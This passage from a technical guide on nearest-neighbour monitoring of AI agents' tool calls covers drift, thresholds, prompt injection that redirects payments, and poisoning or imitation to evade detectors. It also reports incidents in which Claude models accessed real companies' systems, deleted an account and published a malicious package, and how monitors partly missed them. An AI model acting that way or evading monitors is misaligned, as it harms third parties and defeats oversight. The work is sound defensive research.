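Repetition within sessions can make the estimate too low. Suppose 100 unusual requests each led the agent to make three similar calls in one session. Each of these kinds of call appears three times in the log, so the 300 calls add nothing to $K_1$. Yet each call would have been new to a log that lacked its session. The shop should instead count the calls whose kind occurs in only one session, which again gives 3%.

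The shop can also check whether more logging would help. If the estimate fell from 6% after 5,000 calls to 3% after 10,000, the log's coverage of normal calls is improving quickly. If it fell only from 3.2% to 3%, the shop's work has a long tail of rare requests, and another month of logging will remove few false alarms.

### New agents, tools and customers

The missing share is largest when the log is empty or comes from a different agent. The developer of *agentnorm*, a software library that compares agent runs with past ones by methods other than nearest neighbours, measured this cold-start problem. After fitting on one group of agents, the library's five detectors together flagged every harmless run of a real agent outside the group. The detector for unfamiliar tools alone flagged every run, because none of the agent's tools was in the training data. The detector for the number of calls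 flagged 54% of the runs, and the other three flagged none. This evidence comes from one deployment and only tens of real runs, but it fits what Abbasi and colleagues found when they hid tool names from trained detectors.

The operator can borrow a log from similar agents and replace it gradually. This works only for features that mean the same thing for both agents. The library shares data on response sizes and the order of calls between agents, but not the number of calls, since one agent may need three and another forty. A borrowed k-NN log also makes the monitor treat everything the other agent does as normal. If the shop borrowed the log of a warehouse agent that emails lists of orders to couriers, a support agent could send similar lists without raising an alarm.

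When the shop adds a tool, it can record the addition once and have staff review the first calls together, instead of reporting each call as an anomaly. A call to a tool that nobody added is then a much stronger warning. The gateway needs an up-to-date list of tools to do this, and the list can change quickly. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a test feature that lets an application add a tool or change its parameters during a conversation.

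The third option is to suspend alarms while the log fills. In simulated runs, the library's fitted detectors caught 98.7% of runs with three extra copies of normal calls, and all runs in which the agent repeated one call ten times. With the relevant detectors suspended for a new agent version, the library caught neither problem in any of 1,000 runs. The suspension can also last a long time. The shop's order-cancellation tool receives about 20 of every 10,000 calls, so the shop would have to log about 49,500 calls, five times its whole current log, to collect the 99 cancellation calls needed for a 1% threshold.

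The cold-start problem never ends because new customers keep arriving. Each first-time buyer brings a new name, address and card, and a separate log for each customer would be nearly empty for most of them. Comparing every call with the calls for all customers avoids the nearly empty logs, but then the distance cannot show whether a card belongs to the customer. The shop can check this by comparing the card with the order record, which needs no history of calls.

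### A new model behind the same agent

A log that covers today's calls well can become outdated when the operator changes the model. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models on the same tasks with the same surrounding program. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each made 13 to 14 calls per task to the business software, but GPT-5.5 looked up records of its earlier work 6.41 times per task, compared with 0.14 for GPT-5.4. Upgrading from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 would raise these lookups from about 1% to about a third of the two kinds of call combined.

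Coding agents have changed in similar ways. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared ten agents built on older models. A classifier identified the agent behind a run from its pattern of actions 85.7% of the time, against 11.1% by chance. *Claude Code EAP Report* (Christie, 2026) analysed 2,837 of one user's tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, before and after a model upgrade.

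| Change of model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 (Huang and colleagues) | Lookups of earlier work per task | 0.14 | 6.41 |
| Claude 3.7 to Claude 4 (Oderinwale) | Steps per run | 33.6 | 64.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 (Christie) | Tool calls per task | 8.9 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 (Christie) | Tasks that used planning mode | 1.8% | 12.3% |

Huang and colleagues' comparison is the cleanest because the tasks were identical. Christie's user gave the newer model somewhat harder work, and all of that model's data came from two weeks, so something other than the model may have caused part of the increase.

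The direction of change from one model to the next is hard to predict. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* states that Opus 4.7 calls tools less often than Opus 4.6 and starts fewer subagents (agents that take over part of a task). According to Anthropic's guidance for the later Opus 5, that model delegates to subagents more readily than its predecessors.

The effect of such changes depends on what the monitor compares. If the log already contains lookups, each extra one may have a close match, in which case a detector that scores single calls will not flag it. A detector that compares whole sessions may flag most of those with many more lookups than before, as Dubey's monitor did after a change of model.

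Providers can also update a hosted model's weights, safety policies and servers without changing the address that applications use, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The test did not cover tool calls.

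### Changed settings and prompts

Settings can change tool use too. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* states that this model calls search and retrieval tools less often at low effort, a setting that limits how much it reasons. An operator may change the effort without noticing, because Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Opus 5.5 to medium. An application that never specifies the setting therefore gets a different one when it upgrades from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

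Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces user complaints to three such changes in 2026. On March 4, the company lowered Claude Code's default effort. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour, which led to repetition and odd tool choices. On April 16, it added an instruction to write shorter messages. At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems.

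*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) covers 234,760 Claude Code tool calls logged by one engineering team over the same months. InfoQ (2026) credits the audit to Stella Laurenzo. Between early February and mid-March, file reads fell from 46.5% to 31.0% of calls, and edits rose from 7.1% to 15.4%. The share of edits made to files that the agent had not recently read grew from 6.2% to 33.7%.

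The three product changes do not explain all of this. Reads per edit had already fallen from 6.3 to 2.8 by the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first change. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and the team was running many more agents by March, so a new model and different work may both have contributed. Whatever the cause, a reference log from early February would have been a poor description of normal work six weeks later.

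A shift in the mix of calls can raise the false-positive rate even if no individual call looks different. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of normal edits and 0.5% of all other normal calls. The overall false-positive rate is 0.82% when edits make up 7.1% of calls, and rises to 1.19%, about 45% higher, when they make up 15.4%.

The wording of prompts and tool descriptions also affects tool use. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) gave small open models the same questions in five wordings. On one question about a molecule, Qwen3-8B called the right tool under four wordings but called no tool under the fifth and tried to count the atoms itself. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), GPT-4.1 could choose between two versions of a tool that differed only in their descriptions. It correctly used the version with an added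 numerical claim in 56.8% of cases and the original in 45.3%. Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no preference.

### Renamed tools and new work

Renaming a tool can make every call to it look new. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a household simulation with 13 tools. In one variant, the researchers renamed "Go" to "NavigateTo" and its parameter "receptacle" to "destination". In another, they merged the 13 tools into 5 and made the original operation a parameter. The agent could still do the same things, but a detector that keeps a separate log for each tool would have had no earlier calls to compare with the new ones. In a commercial example, Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own platform no longer accepts an older computer-use tool and needs a differently named set of tools instead. If the shop stores the original text of its calls, it can rewrite the old entries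 in the new form and embed them again.

The data that tools return can also change. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) reports that one data source silently switched from percentages to decimals, so that 75 became 0.75. A reviewing agent noticed the shift in the distribution of values. A k-NN detector might have missed it, because 0.75 is an ordinary value in a log of percentages from 0 to 100, and only the sudden increase in the number of values below 1 was unusual.

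Agents explore when their environment changes. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the average number of rounds of tool calls per task rose from 10.72 to 12.70 when the environment changed without notice, and fell back to 11.21 by the fourth affected task. The monitor may therefore receive a short burst of unusual lookups after a change, followed by a new routine.

Users also give agents different work over time. Using comparable freelance jobs, Anthropic estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Some changes recur every year. In January, the shop's agent will handle many returns of Christmas presents from people who did not place the order. A log collected in autumn will contain few such requests, and the January ones will resemble attempts to obtain someone else's refund.

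### Adding calls to the log

The simplest way to keep up is to append recent normal calls. Suppose log $B$ contains everything in log $A$ and some additional calls. The k calls in $A$ that are closest to a new call $x$ are also in $B$, so the k-th closest call in $B$ cannot be farther away:

$$r_k^B(x) \le r_k^A(x)$$

If the threshold $\tau$ stays fixed, every call that the old log accepted is still accepted:

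$$\{x : r_k^A(x) \le \tau\} \subseteq \{x : r_k^B(x) \le \tau\}$$

Appending calls to the log therefore cannot shrink the accepted region. The same is true when the score is the mean distance to the k closest calls. On any fixed test set, appending cannot increase false alarms, but it cannot increase recall either. This argument assumes an exact search and an unchanged distance measure. It does not cover LOF or the ratio that FT-ANN appears to use.

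In the earlier five-call example, with k = 1 and a threshold of 2, the strange call at (3,3) raises an alarm because its nearest logged call is 2.83 away. If the shop adds a harmless call at (2,2) to the log, the distance falls to 1.41 and the strange call passes. If the monitor then automatically adds the strange call to the log, a call at (4.4,4.4) will also pass, at a distance of 1.98. Each automatic refit can extend the accepted region by up to the threshold, even if no attacker deliberately contaminates the log.

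Adding only calls that raised no alarm to the log also causes repeated false alarms. The first question about a product recall raises an alarm and stays out of the log, so the next one is just as unfamiliar. Staff have to add the calls they have cleared as false alarms, and one such call is not enough if k is above 1.

Growth also loosens a fixed threshold in a predictable way. By the density estimate from the section on distance scores, the detector accepts a call when the estimated density around it is at least

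$$\frac{k}{n V_d\, \tau^d}$$

This cut-off is inversely proportional to $n$. If the log grows tenfold while $k$ and $\tau$ stay the same, the detector accepts calls that are about ten times as rare. The shop should therefore reset the threshold whenever it refits, using recent sessions that are not in the reference log. If the log has only grown, the new threshold will usually be lower. If the new threshold is higher, recent normal calls are farther from the log than earlier ones were, and staff should find out why before accepting the new threshold.

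### Removing calls

Deleting calls from the log can increase a new call's distance to its nearest neighbour but never reduce it, so with a fixed threshold it can only shrink the accepted region. Some deletions are necessary. If the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, the log still contains refunds for items returned after 20 days, and these make a refund that now breaks the rules look routine. Adding new refunds to the log does not correct this.

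A sliding window deletes automatically by keeping, for example, only the latest 10,000 calls. It removes outdated behaviour but also forgets rare work. If some legitimate task occurs independently about once in 10,000 calls, the chance that the window contains no example is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 37\%$$

With k = 3, the chance of having too few examples is 92%. A window of a few months also drops last January's returns before the next January. The shop can use a window for common calls and permanently keep checked examples of rare and seasonal work, provided it reviews those examples when its rules change.

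When an agent moves to a new model version, the operator has to decide whether to keep the old log. For a monitor that reads agents' reasoning, *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that the operator suspend the agent, discard the old baseline, clear the stored runs, and reinstate the agent only after a new validation. The agentnorm library also keeps a separate baseline for each version, but it lets the agent continue with some detectors suspended.

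Discarding the log prevents outdated comparisons but causes another cold start. The library's developer says that agent versions change weekly. The shop needed several weeks to log 10,000 calls, so its log would never fill if it were discarded every week. A practical compromise is to run the new version on a few hundred stored customer requests in a test copy of the shop's systems. The shop can start the new log with these calls and keep the old calls for tools whose use has not changed. The requests must be recent, or the new log will lack the same normal calls as the old one.

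### Detecting drift

The same stored requests can measure how much an update changes. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, suggests computing the share of fixed requests on which the old and new versions produce different outcomes, such as answering or passing the case to a person. This needs no labels and can be done before release, but it misses changes within the same outcome, such as a refund of a different amount. Agents also vary from run to run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reviews work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that repeat runs of the same model version differed in 2.8% or 7.0% of cases, depending on the model. The shop could learn how much disagreement is normal by running the old version twice.

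The share of sessions that raise an alarm is the easiest quantity to watch after release. An operator who repeats an ordinary statistical test after every session will eventually see a false sign of drift. In simulations by the library's developer, the true alarm rate stayed at 1% for 10,000 runs. An exact test with a 5% error level, repeated after every run, wrongly reported an increase in 35% of the simulations. A sequential test, which corrects for repeated checking, did so in 3%.

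The sequential test is slow. When the alarm rate doubled from 1% to 2% after 1,000 normal runs, the test needed a median of 1,460 further runs to detect the change. When the rate doubled after 5,000 normal runs, the median was 2,724, because a long history at the lower rate counts as evidence against a change. The shop handled fewer than twice 1,460 sessions while collecting its whole log. The test needs no labels, but without them it cannot distinguish drift from a wave of attacks.

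A two-sample test compares the calls themselves instead of counting alarms. One version uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which combines average similarities within and between two groups:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{K}(\text{old}, \text{old}) + \overline{K}(\text{new}, \text{new}) - 2\,\overline{K}(\text{old}, \text{new})$$

Here $\overline{K}$ is the average similarity between members of the groups, measured by a suitable function. The value is close to zero when both groups come from the same distribution. To judge whether it is too large, the operator repeatedly shuffles members between the groups and recomputes it. The shop would have to shuffle whole sessions, because calls within a session are related. This test could detect the switch from percentages to decimals, or a rise in edits, even if no single value or edit was unusual.

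The agentnorm library applies this test to a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. With ten prompts, it distinguished Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Amazon's Nova Pro 99% of the time, but Claude Haiku 4.5 from Nova Lite only 47% of the time. With 20 prompts, it distinguished Haiku from Nova Lite 96% of the time. Two versions of one model may be harder to separate than models from different companies. The test also hardly ever reacted when only the documents supplied to the model changed, so it would miss drift that comes from an agent's surroundings. It needs no labels, and how soon it detects a change depends on how often the operator collects new answers.

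### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Drift breaks exchangeability, on which conformal p-values depend. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the error level after each case instead of assuming that the future resembles the past. Adapted to a monitor, the rule raises an alarm when a call's p-value is at most $\alpha_t$, then updates the level:

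$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target false-positive rate, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $e_t$ is 1 if a normal call raised an alarm and 0 otherwise. A false alarm makes the monitor less sensitive, and every quiet call makes it slightly more sensitive. Over $T$ calls, the average of $e_t$ stays within

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}$$

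of the target, whatever the order of the calls. With a 1% target and $\gamma$ = 0.005, this is 2 percentage points after 10,000 calls and 0.2 after 100,000. The guarantee is therefore of little use to the shop until it has handled many more calls.

The rule requires labels, because $e_t$ depends on whether a flagged call was normal. If the shop skips the review and counts every alarm as false, the rule controls the total alarm rate instead, and alarms on real attacks also make the monitor less sensitive. With the same settings, one alarm lowers the level from 1% to 0.505%, and a second on the next call lowers it to 0.01%. The smallest p-value that 999 calibration calls can produce is 0.1%, so the monitor cannot raise another alarm for the next 18 calls, during which an agent could finish emailing customer data to an attacker.

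Reviewing the alarms avoids most of this, and staff have to read them anyway. A cleared alarm counts as 1, a confirmed attack leaves the level unchanged, and the shop can treat calls without an alarm as 0 because nearly all of them are normal. The level can then change only as fast as staff review alarms. If an update on Friday evening doubles the number of false alarms, the threshold will stay where it is until somebody reads them.

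## Harmful calls that resemble normal ones

A harmful call can look normal even if the agent's work has not changed and nobody is attacking it. Suppose a customer reports that the kettle in order 5127 arrived damaged. The agent misreads the number, looks up order 5172, another customer's €40 kettle, and refunds that order to the card that paid for it. The call contains a real order, the correct price and the original card, just like the refunds in the log. Checking the card against the order record would not expose the mistake, because finding it requires comparing the order number with the customer's request.

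An attacker can cause a harmful call that resembles a normal one. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. Text planted elsewhere tells the agent to send the $100 to a different account. The tool and the amount stay the same, so a monitor can detect the attack only from the recipient. Even an unfamiliar account number is normal if the agent often pays new suppliers.

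### The limit set by overlap

Let $P_0$ be the distribution of normal calls under the chosen representation, and $P_1$ that of harmful calls. Their total variation distance (TV) is one minus their overlap:

$$\text{TV} = 1 - \sum_z \min\{P_0(z), P_1(z)\}$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no harmful call ever has the same representation as a normal one. A detector raises an alarm on some set $A$ of representations, so its recall is $P_1(A)$ and its false-positive rate is $P_0(A)$. These two probabilities cannot differ by more than TV on any set. Therefore

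$$\text{recall} \le \text{false-positive rate} + \text{TV}$$

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies this inequality to detectors of AI-written text. Hu and Wang (2026) prove it for monitors of AI agents in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*. If harmful and normal calls have the same distribution, a detector that flags 1% of normal calls can catch at most 1% of harmful ones, whatever anomaly score or value of k it uses.

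Suppose 80% of the shop's harmful calls are distributed exactly like normal calls, and the other 20% are unlike any normal call. The total variation (TV) distance between harmful and normal calls is then 0.2. Adding this to a false-positive rate of 1% gives an upper bound of 21% on recall, and the best possible detector reaches 20.8%. If one call in 10,000 is harmful, only about 0.2% of that detector's alarms are correct.

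AUROC has a ceiling too. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives it as

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

which is 0.68 here, although the best detector in this example reaches only 0.60. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) expresses the limit as an error rate. With equal numbers of both kinds, the smallest average error is half the overlap, or 40% in this example. That figure is less useful to the shop, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be wrong about only one call in 10,000.

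The AUROC formula also gives the minimum total variation distance (TV) for a measured AUROC. The graph network that Zavrak trained on metadata had an AUROC of 0.640, which requires a TV of at least 0.15. With content, it reached 0.891, which requires a TV of at least 0.53. The content of attacked and normal sessions therefore overlapped by at most 47% in that benchmark, although part of the separation may come from differences in style between the language models.

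A nearest-neighbour detector can perform much worse than the best possible rule, which compares how common a call is among harmful calls with how common it is among normal ones. The k-NN score estimates only how common the call is among normal ones. If every harmful call is a routine refund, and the normal calls include some oddly worded emails, the harmful calls will score as less anomalous than many normal ones. AUROC could then be below 0.5 even though the two distributions differ.

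More data does not reliably solve this problem. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that when normal and outlying data may overlap, no method is guaranteed to approach the best achievable AUROC in every case. In a simulation by Gu and colleagues, as a cluster of five anomalies moved towards normally distributed data, the neighbour-based detector misclassified more and more normal points at the edge.

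### Information that reduces the overlap

The limit applies to one representation, so the operator can raise it by adding information. Suppose wrong refunds look exactly like correct ones until the shop records whether the refunded order number matches the one in the customer's request. If the numbers match in 99% of normal refunds and 5% of wrong ones, TV rises from 0 to 0.94. Flagging every mismatch would catch 95% of wrong refunds, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

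A k-NN detector might still miss harmful calls that resemble normal ones. If a shop's log holds about 2,500 refunds and 1% are harmless mismatches, perhaps because customers gave the wrong number, the log contains about 25 such mismatches. With k = 3, a harmful refund could have three close neighbours among those 25 and score as normal. Extra information separates the harmful refunds from the harmless ones, but the distance score may not use it.

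The table compares four kinds of information that the shop could add.

| Information | What it can expose | What can still look normal |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The agent refunded an order that the customer did not mention | A dishonest customer asks for a refund on someone else's order |
| The recipient's identity | The refunded order does not belong to the logged-in customer | The right customer receives a refund that store policy forbids |
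| The data's origin | An email address came from a delivery note, not from the customer's account | The user told the agent to use an address from a document |
| The preceding calls | The agent refunded the same order twice, or never looked it up | An attack follows the usual order of calls |

Several recent systems treat the user's request as the source of permission. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent should not be able to call a tool, even a properly authenticated one, unless the request justifies the effect. The system in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) treats the request as trusted and every webpage, email and tool response as untrusted. It also clears permissions after each task, so that one customer's request cannot authorise a call made for the next customer.

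The origin of a call's details is by itself a poor guide to whether the call is harmful, because legitimate tasks often depend on outside text. Li and colleagues describe a website that emails a login code and tells the agent to enter it on another page. *AgentTracer* (2026) allows a document or other source to supply missing details only if the user's request explicitly permits it. In the bill example, the user chose the bill as the source of the recipient, so the agent may use an account number from the bill but not one from an unrelated message.

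ToolFence checks each argument's source in this way, along with the recipient, the stage of the task and the number of calls allowed. On the AgentDojo benchmark with Qwen3-max, it reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0%, while the task completion rate without attacks fell by 2 percentage points. ToolFence uses permission rules and a language model rather than distances, so its result is evidence that this information is useful, but does not show that k-NN detection would work.

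### Harm spread over many calls

Some harm is visible only across calls. An agent that issues one €40 refund is doing its job, but one that issues 30 in a session probably is not. If each call provides a little evidence, a monitor can add it up. Suppose each of $n$ calls has a total variation distance $\delta$ between its normal and harmful versions, and the calls are independent. The proof in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* implies that

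$$\text{TV}_n \ge 1 - 2e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

With $\delta$ = 0.3, 67 calls guarantee a combined distance of 0.9. With $\delta$ = 0.1, the same guarantee takes about 600 calls, and the shop's sessions have only four. The guarantee also requires every call to carry some evidence, so it does not help with a single bad refund among normal ones.

If each call on its own is indistinguishable from a normal one, the evidence has to come from how the calls fit together. Hu and Wang studied attacks that split a harmful program across several steps, so that an agent assembles it only at the end. They tested a trained prompt-injection detector on single steps in AgentDojo. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.84 when the pieces kept suspicious traces, but about 0.50 when each piece looked ordinary.

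Giving the detector all the pieces joined together left its AUROC at about 0.50, while a measure of whether the pieces could form one object reached 1.000. A monitor that reads the whole trace therefore still needs features that capture the relevant relation between calls.

Hu and Wang also trained a one-class model on harmless assembled outputs. It detected the assembled attacks with a mean AUROC of 0.874 across different ways of disguising them. This is the closest of their tests to one-class monitoring of agents, but the AUROC fell below chance without the feature that measured how much the output resembled program code. A series of wrongful refunds contains no code, so the shop would need other features, such as the number of refunds, their total value and the number of customers whose records the agent opened.

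Features of whole runs can also mislead. On R-Judge, a benchmark of agent safety, Hu and Wang found that a classifier using only run length had an AUROC of 0.940, which fell to chance when attacks and normal runs had matching lengths. Skynet also scores whole runs, and its recall was lowest on indirect prompt injection.

Scoring whole traces also delays detection and leaves fewer data points. A monitor that waits for the session to finish cannot stop the refunds. The shop could instead compare running totals with those of normal sessions after the same number of calls, and stop the agent at the fifth refund rather than learn of 30 refunds the next day. If the refunds are spread over many sessions, the shop has to add them up by card, customer or day. But 30 days of logs give only 30 daily totals, and a conformal threshold with a 1% target needs 99.

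### Suitable actions against the wrong targets

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security exercises. Each exercise asked the model to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Scanning machines and trying passwords were normal steps in such an exercise, but some of the targets were real companies' systems.

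In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the text on its assigned target, then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user records and deleted an account. In another, an internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically, and broke into neighbouring third-party systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

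Anthropic later tested whether its two monitors would have caught three of the incidents. One is a classifier that can block an action before it runs, and the other uses a language model to review stored transcripts.

| Model in the incident | Actions the blocking classifier would have stopped | Result of the later review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, or about 50% with the model's reasoning removed |
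| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, probably only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

Anthropic suggests the 7% figure may be low because the run looked unusually like a regular exercise and the classifier's instructions allowed such exercises. The later review did not flag the research model's calls and tool responses themselves, perhaps because the transcript alone gave little sign of harm. A third set of classifiers, which block cyberattacks by users, flagged more than 40% of turns in each incident. But they also flagged many turns before the models reached the internet, so they would have stopped the permitted exercise too.

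Anthropic did not test a nearest-neighbour detector, so we can only infer how one would have performed. A reference log of earlier exercises would contain many scans, password attempts and uses of stolen credentials, so the research model's attacks would probably have had close neighbours in it. The addresses would have differed, but addresses also differ between legitimate exercises.

The Mythos 5 run would probably have been easier to notice. The model took hundreds of actions to try to get email accounts, a phone number and money, including cryptocurrency. Anthropic considers many of these actions unlikely to be part of such an exercise, so a k-NN detector might have given them high scores. They came more than 800 actions before the model published the package, so staff reading the alarms would have had time to intervene.

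A monitor could not have used the user's request to tell the real targets from the simulated ones, because none of the instructions listed the systems in scope. A list of the exercise's own addresses would have let it do so. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, it first looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, rather than for unusual behaviour. This stage passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

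More context can also hide harm if the agent wrote that context. Anthropic showed the tool responses from the Mythos 5 run to separate copies of the model, one response at a time. The copies classified 79% of the responses as coming from real systems. During the run, in about 1% of its actions, the model clearly stated that the systems were real. Its claims that everything was simulated also led the monitor that reviewed its reasoning to the same conclusion. A k-NN detector that reads only calls and responses would avoid that influence, but it could not identify which systems were real either.

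### Deliberate imitation

The overlap limit applies whether harmful calls resemble normal ones by accident or by design. Research on intrusion detection has long treated deliberate imitation as a separate type of attack. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) distinguishes it from contaminating a detector's training data and from sending junk to cause so many false alarms that the operator switches the detector off.

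Imitating normal calls can force an attacker to make many of them. If refunds above €50 raise an alarm, stealing €900 in €40 refunds takes 23 calls, and a limit on the number of refunds per card could stop most of them. Theft of customer data is harder to limit this way, because one ordinary-looking email may be enough.

The best features are ones that an outsider cannot change. Someone who controls a webpage or delivery note can change the wording and length of a tool response, and longer responses defeated one of the trained detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested. That person cannot normally change the customer's login, the gateway's record of where a value came from or the number of refunds already issued. The customer's request is harder to classify because a stranger who plants text in a delivery note cannot edit it, but the customer who writes it may be dishonest. The shop should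 therefore check the customer's identity separately.

### Contamination of the log

Even accidental contamination of the training data can damage a detector that uses neighbours. In *ARES*, Goodge and colleagues (2022) tested a method related to k-NN that compares how well a neural network reconstructs an item with how well it reconstructs the item's neighbours. They added anomalies to a training set of handwritten digits and measured the average AUROC.

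| Share of anomalies in the training data | AUROC with 10 neighbours | AUROC with 100 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.979 | 0.978 |
| 0.5% | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| 1% | 0.825 | 0.960 |
| 2% | 0.907 | 0.933 |

Using more neighbours helped, most clearly at 1%. With 10 neighbours, the result was worse at 1% than at 2%, so chance may explain part of that drop.

The proof by Gu and colleagues explains why a larger k protects the mean-distance score. Suppose the log contains $b$ bad entries, and every attack lies at least $\eta$ from every normal call. At most $b$ of an attack's $k$ neighbours can be bad entries, and the others are at least $\eta$ away. If $k$ is larger than $b$, its score is therefore at least

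$$\bar{s}_k \ge \left(1 - \frac{b}{k}\right)\eta$$

With 10 bad entries and k = 20, an attack keeps at least half that distance. The guarantee gives no protection when $\eta$ is close to zero, as with the wrong-customer refund.

Deliberate contamination is a greater danger when the detector keeps learning from new data. Kloft and Laskov derived limits for a simpler detector related to k-NN, one that measures distance from the average of its stored data. They assumed that an outside attacker knows the detector and its data but can only add new entries. The table gives the limits on how far the average can move, in multiples of the distance that triggers an alarm. $n$ is the number of stored entries at the start, $i$ is the number of hostile entries added, and $\nu$ is the hostile share of new data.

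| How the detector learns | Limit on the shift |
|---|---|
| It keeps every entry | $\ln(1 + i/n)$ |
| It keeps a fixed number of entries, replacing its current average with each update | $i/n$ |
| As above, with a cap on the hostile share of new data | $\nu/(1-\nu)$ on average, however long the attack lasts |

For a log of 10,000 entries, an attacker needs at least 190,000 hostile entries to move the average by three times the alarm distance if the detector keeps every entry, but only 30,000 if it keeps a fixed number. Keeping every entry is safer because each new one moves the average less, but this also makes the detector slower to adapt to legitimate changes. Kloft and Laskov also tested a rule that replaces the stored entry closest to each new one. They expected it to be harder to exploit, but the average still shifted in proportion to the number of hostile entries.

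Capping the share of new data that hostile outsiders can contribute gives much stronger protection. With a 5% cap, the average shift cannot exceed about 0.05 alarm distances. In tests with real web requests and 20 kinds of attack, Kloft and Laskov calculated that an outsider would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to succeed, depending on the attack. When they simulated one attack calculated to need 15.2%, it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

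These limits do not apply to k-NN detection. One entry among 10,000 barely changes an average, but with k = 1 it can make similar calls look normal. A cap of 5% would allow 500 hostile entries in the shop's log, far more than any practical value of k.

### Protecting the log

The shop can apply the cap to neighbours instead of the whole log, counting at most one neighbour from each customer. A person with one account can then supply only one of the k neighbours, however many requests they send. With k = 5, the mean-distance score keeps at least 80% of the distance, by the formula above. Someone with five accounts could still supply all five neighbours, so the rule works best where accounts are hard to create.

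Staff can also vet calls before adding them to the log. Checking every call would take too long, but they could check those that would most extend the accepted region, and any that would be the only close neighbours for calls to a sensitive tool. If staff see only the call, they can miss the same mistakes as the detector. They would need to see the customer's request to recognise that the refund for order 5172 was a mistake.

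Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-positive rate reliably. If the rate has risen above a set limit, the operator pauses learning and restores an earlier version of the detector. With a limit of 0.5% and a hostile share of 5%, they calculate that the average shift is at most 0.058 alarm distances. The shop's log grows slowly, so it would need more than a day's calls for a reliable estimate. A pause also stops the detector from learning legitimate changes, and an outsider who can cause false alarms could deliberately trigger a pause.

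Keeping the log and threshold secret makes imitation harder, but it gives only weak protection. Kloft and Laskov follow Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows how it works. They point out that someone who can observe similar traffic can build nearly the same model. The shop's customers cannot see its log, but they know what an ordinary refund request looks like and can see which of their own requests succeed.

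## Combining the detector with other checks

The shop can combine the detector with checks that use other information, such as the order record or the customer's request. These checks differ in the resources they need and the errors they tend to make.

| Check | Information it uses | Main cost | Delay | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour detector | Logged normal calls | Staff time spent on false alarms | Milliseconds for a small log | Flags rare legitimate calls, misses harm that looks routine |
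| Explicit permissions | Written rules and business records | Writing and updating the rules | Very short | Block legitimate exceptions, miss whatever a broad rule allows |
| Model of allowed sequences | Verified normal sessions | Updates when tools or tasks change | Milliseconds | Blocks rare sequences, misses attacks in the usual order |
| Classifier trained on attacks | Labelled normal and harmful cases | Collecting labels | Short for a small model | Fails on tools and attacks unlike its training data |
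| Language-model reviewer | The user's request and the agent's calls | Running a model on each call | Usually the longest | Misjudges what the user authorised |

### Permissions and approvals

*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) describes a policy check that runs before every call and can allow the call, deny it, require approval or change it, for example by removing sensitive text. The shop could deny any refund that exceeds the order's price or goes to a different card, and require approval for refunds above €200. Such rules need no log, so they work from the first day.

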